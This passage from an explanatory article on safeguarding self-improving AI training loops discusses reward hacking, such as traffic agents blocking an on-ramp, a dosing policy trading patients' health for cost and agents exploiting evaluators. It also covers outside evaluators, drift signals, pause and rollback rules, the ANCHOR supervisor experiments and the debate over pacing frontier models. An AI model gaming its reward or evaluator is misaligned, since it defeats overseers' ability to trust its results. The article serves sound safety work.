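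A failed retraining test means that the reward model is unsafe to reuse for training another model. The current agent may still be good. In HalfCheetah, the reward models trained alongside the best agents produced the worst new ones. A new policy's high score on the frozen reward isn't enough to pass the test, because the policy may have earned it by exploiting the reward. McKinney and colleagues could check against the true reward, but a team without one needs an evaluator that wasn't involved in the training loop.

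Some rewards do survive the test. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \hat r_{\text{written}} + g_t$$

In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a simulated person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction $g_t$ then trains on all the comparisons so far. Training keeps the correction small for both behaviours in a pair if the written reward ranked them correctly. If the ranking was wrong, training keeps the correction small only for the better behaviour, so the correction fixes the ranking mostly by lowering the reward for the worse one.

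One written reward measured the average speed of highway traffic, and the self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp so that nobody could merge. Another gave too much weight to the cost of treating diabetes, and the policy sacrificed patients' health to save money. After the rewards were repaired, new policies with different random seeds reached near-optimal results on traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdown rules.

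Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained the new policies for longer than any policy had trained during the repair. Results improved on the pandemic task and did not decline on traffic, but they eventually deteriorated on insulin dosing. The averages come from three random seeds and simulated preferences, but the insulin result shows that a reward can pass the test at one length of training and fail at another. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. A team that plans to train for longer should run the test for at least as long.

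### Evaluators, partners and tasks from outside the loop

If every evaluator the loop has produced overlooks invented citations, an agent that invents them can pass all the checks so far. Zong and colleagues name exploitation of the evaluator, overfitting to a partner and collapse of diversity as failures that a rising success rate can hide. They recommend evaluators held out from training, alongside fixed benchmarks, tests against earlier partners and experiments that remove one component at a time. (The freeze test helps with the last of these, by showing which components influence each other.)

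An outside evaluator must have had no part in training the agent or choosing between its versions, as the Red Queen prover's results showed. Human reviewers who don't know which system produced the work are usually the best choice. A different AI judge is cheaper, but it may have the same preferences as the judge in the loop, especially if both descend from the same model. Disagreement between the two judges therefore reveals a problem more reliably than agreement rules one out.

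Partners are easier to obtain because a team can rerun the whole loop with a different random seed. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* proposes using opponents from a separate run as a validation set. Suppose a coder satisfies the reviewer it trained with on 80 percent of tasks but a reviewer from a second run on only 55 percent, and the second run's coder shows the same drop with the first reviewer. Then much of each coder's apparent skill is adaptation to its own reviewer. If the coders do equally well with either reviewer, that explanation becomes less likely, but both runs may still have inherited the same fault from their starting model or labels.

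Partners can also come from outside any run. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* describes a poker experiment in which the designers added fixed, hand-written strategies to the evolving players' opponents. Even a weak fixed partner can be useful, because an agent that starts losing to it has forgotten something.

Outside tasks should test qualities that the loop never rewards. No programming test would have revealed that the coding agent's notes had cut its refusals of harmful requests almost in half. No list of tests covers everything, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in GPT-4o, so a reviewer should also read some of the agent's latest outputs without a scoring guide and ask what has changed.

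Outside tasks, like an anchor, become less reliable for detecting drift if developers use them to choose between versions. A reviewer can reduce this effect by telling the developers only whether a version passed.

### Warning signs between full reviews

Full reviews take time, so a team also needs measures it can compute after every update. KL divergence, output length and diversity are easy to track, but none of them measures quality. The legal model described earlier got worse while its KL divergence stayed low. Answers got longer both in GenEnv, where the improvement was clear, and in the self-rewarding model, where it was less certain.

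How to interpret KL divergence also depends on the reference policy, because staying close to a bad policy doesn't show that the system is working well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a KL penalty can produce a good policy if the reference already performs well enough, and they designed their method for cases where no such reference exists.

For diversity, a team can sort the agent's attempts by approach and calculate an effective number of approaches:

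$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that use approach *i*. Five equally common approaches give *N* = 5. If one of them takes over 90 percent of attempts and the other four share the rest equally, *N* falls to 1.2, even though all five still occur. The fall may mean that the agent has found the best method, or only that it has found the evaluator's favourite.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation | Check that helps to separate them |
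|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence jumps | The agent has learned a new skill | It has found a flaw in the evaluator | An outside evaluator compares work from before and after the jump |
| Answers get longer | The tasks have become harder | The evaluator favours length | Both agents attempt the same old tasks |
| One approach replaces the others | It is the best approach | The evaluator over-rewards it | Outside tasks on which that approach should fail |
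| The evaluator accepts nearly everything | The agent has mastered the tasks | The evaluator has become lenient | The evaluator marks work with deliberate errors |

False alarms are common when a team tracks several measures over many updates. If each of four measures has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at every update, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 updates is 98 percent. An alarm therefore justifies running a check but not discarding the agent.

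### Pausing, rolling back and slowing down

Zong and colleagues recommend isolated deployment, continuous monitoring, rollback to verified states and points at which people can intervene. They acknowledge that they don't develop these into concrete procedures, so what follows is inferred from the experiments and hasn't been tested as a protocol.

A pause rule works best if the team writes it down before the run, when nobody has a rising score to defend. For example, the team could agree to stop all updates if the outside score falls by more than two standard errors while the loop's own score rises. The rule should cover the evaluator and task generator as well as the policy, because they would otherwise keep adapting to an agent that the team already suspects of drifting.

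Rollback also has to cover more than the policy's weights. If the evaluator learned from a drifting agent, restoring an older agent leaves the evaluator's new preferences in place. In the unanchored two-number example, restoring only the policy after three rounds would make both numbers settle at 0.56 instead of 0.67, while restoring only the evaluator would make them settle at 0.77. Real policies are harder to correct than a single number. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model often stayed bad under a better one. The table of old and new versions can help a team decide which parts to restore. The team also has to make this decision for memories, generated tasks and labels from the suspect period.

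If the team restores everything and changes nothing, the loop is likely to drift again. But an earlier version can be better than the newest one, even when the new evidence is accurate, so a team that deletes its earlier versions may have nothing better to return to. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, an agent learned to water tomatoes in a gridworld through ordinary preference learning, and its performance rose and fell as more preference comparisons came in. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model rewarded every visit to a tomato, so the agent stayed at a single one, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each.

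Human review is most useful just before a new evaluator takes over, because the change affects everything the agent learns afterwards. Reviewers could start with the outputs on which the old and new evaluators disagree most. These outputs show what the new evaluator would start to reward, and a person can often judge them faster than a random sample of the same size.

Updating the evaluator less often leaves more time for such reviews and gives the evaluator fewer chances to copy the agent's habits. But the agent then trains longer against the same flaws. Cooper's frozen reward model failed in this way, and the HalfCheetah agents that trained longest between label collections produced the least reusable reward models. Slower evaluator updates are safer only if the team also limits how far the policy can move between them.

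### Supervising the loop while it runs

Correcting a model after training may come too late. Shao and colleagues found that later safety training only partly restored what self-training had damaged. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR* (the name is unrelated to anchors in the sense of fixed labels), instead tested a supervisor that comments during training. They added it to Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two loops in which models train on tasks they generate themselves.

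1. A separate language model reads the proposed tasks, the agent's plans and reasoning, and its final answers.
2. It describes errors, risks and wasted effort in general terms, without supplying a correct answer or a repair.
3. The system adds statistics on how many attempts passed and summarises all the feedback.
4. The summary goes into the agent's instructions for the next training step.

The reward stays the same, so the agent gains nothing directly by pleasing the supervisor. Shi and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed safety prompt, to separate the effect of live feedback from that of good instructions. The table gives results for three of their six models. Lower is better for successful attacks (attempts to obtain harmful answers), and higher is better for resistance to reward hacking.

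| Measure and model | Before training | Loop alone | Fixed prompt | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, R-Zero 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| Successful attacks, Absolute Zero coder 7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Successful attacks, Absolute Zero coder 3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Resistance to reward hacking, R-Zero 8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
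| Resistance to reward hacking, Absolute Zero coder 7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Resistance to reward hacking, Absolute Zero coder 3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Attacks succeeded less often with the supervisor than with the fixed prompt in all six models, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. In the 3-billion-parameter coder, training alone raised the attack rate by 8.5 points, and the supervisor prevented only 1.6 points of that increase. Judging by the percentages, the reward-hacking test probably had about 40 cases, which would make the supervisor's lead over the fixed prompt about 12 cases for R-Zero 8B but only one for each of the two coders in the table. Scores on coding and mathematics stayed within two points of those from the loop alone.

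Removing the pass statistics lowered results the most, by an average of 14.3 percent across five measures. These statistics count successes from the existing verifier and needed no judgement by the supervisor. Removing comments on the agent's reasoning lowered results by 6.2 percent, and removing comments on its final answers lowered them by 1.7 percent. Having the supervisor review 30 to 40 percent of the material gave most of the benefit. With full review, the average time per training step rose by at most about 16 percent in the models for which Shi and colleagues report it.

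These results support adding a supervisor, but they come from runs of at most 400 steps with a supervisor that never changed. Shi and colleagues did not test pauses or rollback. The supervisor also came from the same model family as the R-Zero agents, so it may miss some of the same problems they do. If a team kept or discarded versions based on the supervisor's comments, it would select for agents that looked good to the supervisor, even though the reward did not.

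### A waiting period between models

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so each generation of models is one cycle of the feedback loop. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including one that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay to training at Anthropic.

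Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that such a slowdown is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The United States doesn't lead China by that much, so a long enough slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

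The two sides disagree mainly about how long it takes to make a powerful model safe. For detecting drift, how useful a wait is also depends on what happens during it. Two or three months could be enough to compare old and new versions, retrain a policy and bring in outside reviewers. But faults that appear only after many updates won't show up while updating is paused. In Lo and Zhao's model, an evaluator with a small error could mislead a population for hundreds of generations, and no new generations are produced during a wait between models. Amodei's other principles include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. These would largely determine whether anyone found a fault before the wait ended.
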